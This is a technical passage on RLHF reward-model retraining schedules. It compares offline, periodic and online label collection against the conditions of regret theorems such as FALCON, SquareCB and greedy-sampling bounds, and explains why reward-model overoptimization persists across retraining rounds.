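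An offline guarantee bounds the first reward model's excess risk only on responses like those it was trained on, which came from the original language model. To extend the bound to the trained language model's responses, we would have to multiply it by the largest ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the original model's. If the logarithm of this ratio averages 200, the largest ratio is at least $e^{200}$, or about $7\times10^{86}$, which makes the extended bound useless for any realistic excess risk.

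Later rounds add labels on the responses that caused the problem. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergence for every way of choosing the training data. But each new reward model is accurate mainly on responses like those in its training data, and the language model then moves away from those responses. In every round, the mismatch between the reward model's scores and the gold scores grew again at high divergence. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

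Wolf and colleagues tried training the reward model on three datasets: the newest 1,000 comparisons, all comparisons so far, and 1,000 comparisons sampled equally from all rounds. Training on all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, but by the fourth round it used 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. The equal sample did only slightly better than the newest data, so most of the advantage of keeping old labels seems to come from having more labels rather than from their coverage of earlier models' responses.

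Combining old reward models worked less well than pooling the labels. Averaging the models' scores or weights gave about the same results as using the newest model alone. But with the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched the results from pooled labels by the fourth round.

Restarting the language model from its original weights in each round was the most reliable option. When it continued from the previous round's weights, it couldn't recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. DeepMind's online method also continues from the latest weights. Without the nudge, it collapsed even though new labels arrived every 64 choices, so frequent reward-model updates alone aren't enough to protect the language model.

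The plateau doesn't mean retraining has converged. Wolf and colleagues relate their setup to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they will face. Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. They point out that PPO generally violates the last condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different language model. A neural network's loss also isn't convex in its weights.

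### Matching the schedules to the oracles

The table compares the schedules on the conditions in the oracle definitions and regret theorems. A frozen block is a set of choices the method collects without updating either model.

| Schedule | Frozen block | Labels behind each fit | Independent prompts | How the rater's pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 200,000 choices | All, from one language model | Nearly | Two random samples |
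| Periodic | 25,600 choices | All, from several language models | Nearly | Two random samples |
| Online | 64 choices | Newest 64, continuing from the old weights | Nearly | Two of 16 samples, at random |
| Information-directed | 64 choices | Newest 64, continuing from the old weights | Nearly | Most uncertain pair among 16 samples |
| Wolf and colleagues, all labels | 1,000 choices | All, from several language models | Instructions repeat between rounds | Two random samples |
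| Wolf and colleagues, newest labels | 1,000 choices | Newest 1,000 | Instructions repeat between rounds | Two random samples |

All the schedules meet the condition of frozen data collection within a block. Late in the run, the periodic method's blocks are shorter than FALCON's doubling epochs would be, but Simchi-Levi and Xu note that more frequent refits don't affect FALCON's analysis. The online method's blocks are short enough to treat it as an online oracle whose labels arrive up to 63 rounds late, with the batch-size penalty described earlier.

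The excess-risk definition requires labels collected under one fixed rule. The offline method satisfies this, but it fits the reward model only once, after collecting all the labels. The periodic method pools responses from up to seven language models, so it would need the pooled error bound that FALCON uses. Simchi-Levi and Xu prove that bound only for exact least squares over a finite class.

Online-to-batch conversion doesn't provide that pooled bound, even if each refit processes the labels in the order they arrived. The online guarantee covers the early predictors only on responses from early language models, so their errors on later responses could be large. The conversion could cover the average of the predictors from the final 400 batches, but the periodic method deploys the last checkpoint instead.

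Training only on the newest 1,000 labels is closer to FALCON+. Even then, the labels aren't entirely fresh if the instructions repeat, because earlier labels on the same instructions helped shape the current language model.

Asghari and colleagues shuffle the prompts and never repeat one, which is nearly the same as drawing them independently from a large collection. Their simulated rater has one fixed reward function and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. A deployed system might not meet these two conditions, since users' requests change over time and raters disagree with one another. An online oracle doesn't need independent prompts, but no theorem establishes small regression regret for a nine-billion-parameter network trained with AdamW.

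### What fails without inverse gap weighting

None of the schedules meets the remaining condition, which concerns exploration probabilities. Without the probabilities SquareCB specifies, the single-round inequality that bounds regret in terms of prediction error can fail. Suppose one response is worth 0.5 and another 1, but the reward model predicts 0.5 and 0. A learner that always shows the first response has no prediction error on the responses it shows, so its regression regret is zero, but it still loses 0.5 in reward every round. The oracle's guarantee still holds, but Foster and Rakhlin's regret bound no longer follows from it. The bound for MinMaxDB depends on Saha and Krishnamurthy's sampling rule in the same way.

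FALCON's proof requires exploration that has low predicted regret and covers the policies that look good. Which property fails in the DeepMind experiment depends on what we count as an action. If every possible response is an action, coverage fails, because the language model samples each token from its five most likely options while collecting data. Any response that contains a token outside the top five has probability zero, so the reward model could underrate it for the whole run without getting a label that corrects the mistake.

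If the actions are only the 16 candidates for a prompt, the online method has good coverage, because each candidate reaches the rater with probability 1/8. But it ignores the reward model's scores when choosing the pair. If the best candidate is worth 0.3 more than the average one, the responses shown to the rater are worth 0.3 less than the best in each round on average, however accurate the reward model becomes. In Qin and Zhang's framework, the method therefore has good coverage but not low predicted regret. It can improve only by training the language model to write better candidates.

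The information-directed method fails in another way, because the ensemble determines which pair is queried once the language model has written the 16 candidates. The other 119 pairs have probability zero, so coverage depends on whether the networks in the ensemble disagree where the reward model is wrong. If all 100 networks make the same mistake, the method does not favor pairs that would expose it.

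These failures matter less for the reported win rates, which measure only how the trained model answers held-out prompts. Showing raters a bad response during training adds to regret but doesn't lower the win rate. The experiments can therefore show that a method learns efficiently, even though no regret bound applies to it.

### Relying on the language model's randomness

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes standard online sampling as passive, because it relies on the language model's own randomness for exploration. Recent theory shows that this can be enough if the language model stays close to a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Suppose the goal is to maximize reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. For a reward function $r$, the best policy is then

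$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)} .$$

Greedy sampling puts the fitted reward into this formula and draws responses from the resulting policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response is more than $e^{2\eta}$ times as likely under one such policy as under another. Any response that a later policy might favor therefore already had some chance of appearing in the data.

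*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses a bound of this kind, but its regret bound, given earlier, also depends on the eluder dimension. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove that dependence for independent prompts and a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ that contains the true reward function. With observed rewards, their proof has three steps:

1. The regret in round $t$, measured on the penalized objective, is at most $\eta S_t$. Here $S_t$ is the fitted reward's mean squared error under some policy of the form above.
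2. An exact least-squares fit to all past data has a total squared error of at most $72\log(2|\mathcal{R}|T^3/\delta)$, summed over the policies that collected the data. Each of those policies is within a factor of $e^{2\eta}$ of the one in step 1, so $S_t \le \frac{72\,e^{2\eta}}{t-1}\log(2|\mathcal{R}|T^3/\delta)$.
3. Adding up the rounds gives regret of order $\eta\,e^{2\eta}\log T\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|T/\delta)$.

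The same order holds for Bradley–Terry choices and maximum-likelihood fits if the second response in each pair comes from the reference model.

This result suits periodic retraining because it uses pooled labels from many policies. Wang and colleagues refit after every round, but the calculation also works for blocks of $B$ rounds. After $k$ blocks, the bound on $S_t$ is proportional to $1/(kB)$, so the next block contributes an amount proportional to $1/k$. Apart from the first block, which runs before any model has been fitted, the total still grows logarithmically.

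The constants are large, however. With 1,000 functions, $\eta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound with observed rewards is about 1.7 per round after 200,000 rounds. A language model that is never trained would fall short of the best policy by at most $\eta/8 = 0.125$ per round on this objective, because the penalty limits how much the best policy can gain. The bound takes about four million rounds to fall below 0.125.

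In a simulation with three contexts and three actions, Wang and colleagues found that greedy sampling had much lower regret than an algorithm with an explicit exploration bonus when the penalty was strong. With a weak penalty, greedy sampling could keep choosing bad actions, and the algorithm with the bonus worked better.

Neither language-model experiment keeps the penalty strong enough for this theorem to be useful. Wolf and colleagues give the KL term a weight of 0.0001, which corresponds to $\eta = 10{,}000$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the factor $e^{2\eta}$ is then $e^{20{,}000}$. In the DeepMind experiment, the penalty pulls the language model towards a moving average of its own recent weights, so no fixed reference limits its total drift. Restricting each token to five options also lets a response go from impossible to likely, which makes the ratio infinite.

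The two experiments also sample both responses from the current language model, rather than one from the reference. Kang (2026) analyzes this case in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, where the reward model is refit exactly on all labels after each round and the penalty always refers to the original model. Kang measures the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest, not the average reward of the sampled responses. Under realizability and some regularity conditions, the expected total loss stays below a constant however long the run lasts.

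The main additional condition is that, for every reward function in the class, the best response to each prompt scores higher than every other possible response by at least a fixed margin. A reward function that picks noticeably worse responses then also predicts choices worse by a fixed amount, so enough labels will rule it out. Kang argues that the margin is reasonable if the alternatives differ in ways people can notice. But a language model that samples from its full vocabulary can write the best response with one comma changed, and the condition would require that change to lower the reward by at least the margin.
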